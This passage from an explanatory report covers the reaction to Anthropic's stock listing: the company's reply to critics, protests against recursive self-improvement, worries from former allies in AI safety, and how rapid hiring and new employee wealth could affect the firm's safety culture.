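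Anthropic answered its critics by restating its founding argument, without addressing their specific charges. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center". The most relevant answer came from Dario Amodei on the day of the listing, when he promised to take as long as safety required. Anthropic would have a much stronger reply if it kept that promise even when doing so clearly weakened its position.

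### Former allies and the company's culture

On the day Anthropic began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon spoke to the crowd. Nolan described a wider break between the company and the AI safety community, which had supplied most of its early employees and had long been one of its closest allies.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who works on standards for AI companies, told her that many researchers he knew believed "Anthropic is the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic could be more careful than its competitors and still be more likely to cause the first disaster, if it is ahead in building self-improving AI.

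Nolan also spoke to three former employees and two people familiar with the company. They said Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew from a small group of researchers to more than 5,000 people. Most of that growth came before the IPO. Whether or not it goes public, a company that hires so quickly will take on many people who want the work or the pay but don't share the founders' fears.

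The listing did change employees' wealth. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees together hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell no more than 10% of their holdings on the first day, so they still had a strong interest in the share price. Tallarita said that if the company made safety decisions that hurt profits, "the stock price will react", and investors would have reason to press for different decisions. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, expected the new wealth to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

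Tallarita and Kreps are outside experts, and NPR published their comments two days after the listing, so these are predictions about Anthropic's culture, not observations of it. The mechanism Tallarita describes is plausible, especially for staff whose votes could help remove the Trust. But money could also have the opposite effect, because an employee who has just sold several million dollars' worth of stock can refuse to work on a dangerous project, or leave and criticize the company, with much less fear for their income. Coxon gave up his unvested shares when he resigned, which many of his former colleagues could not easily have afforded to do.
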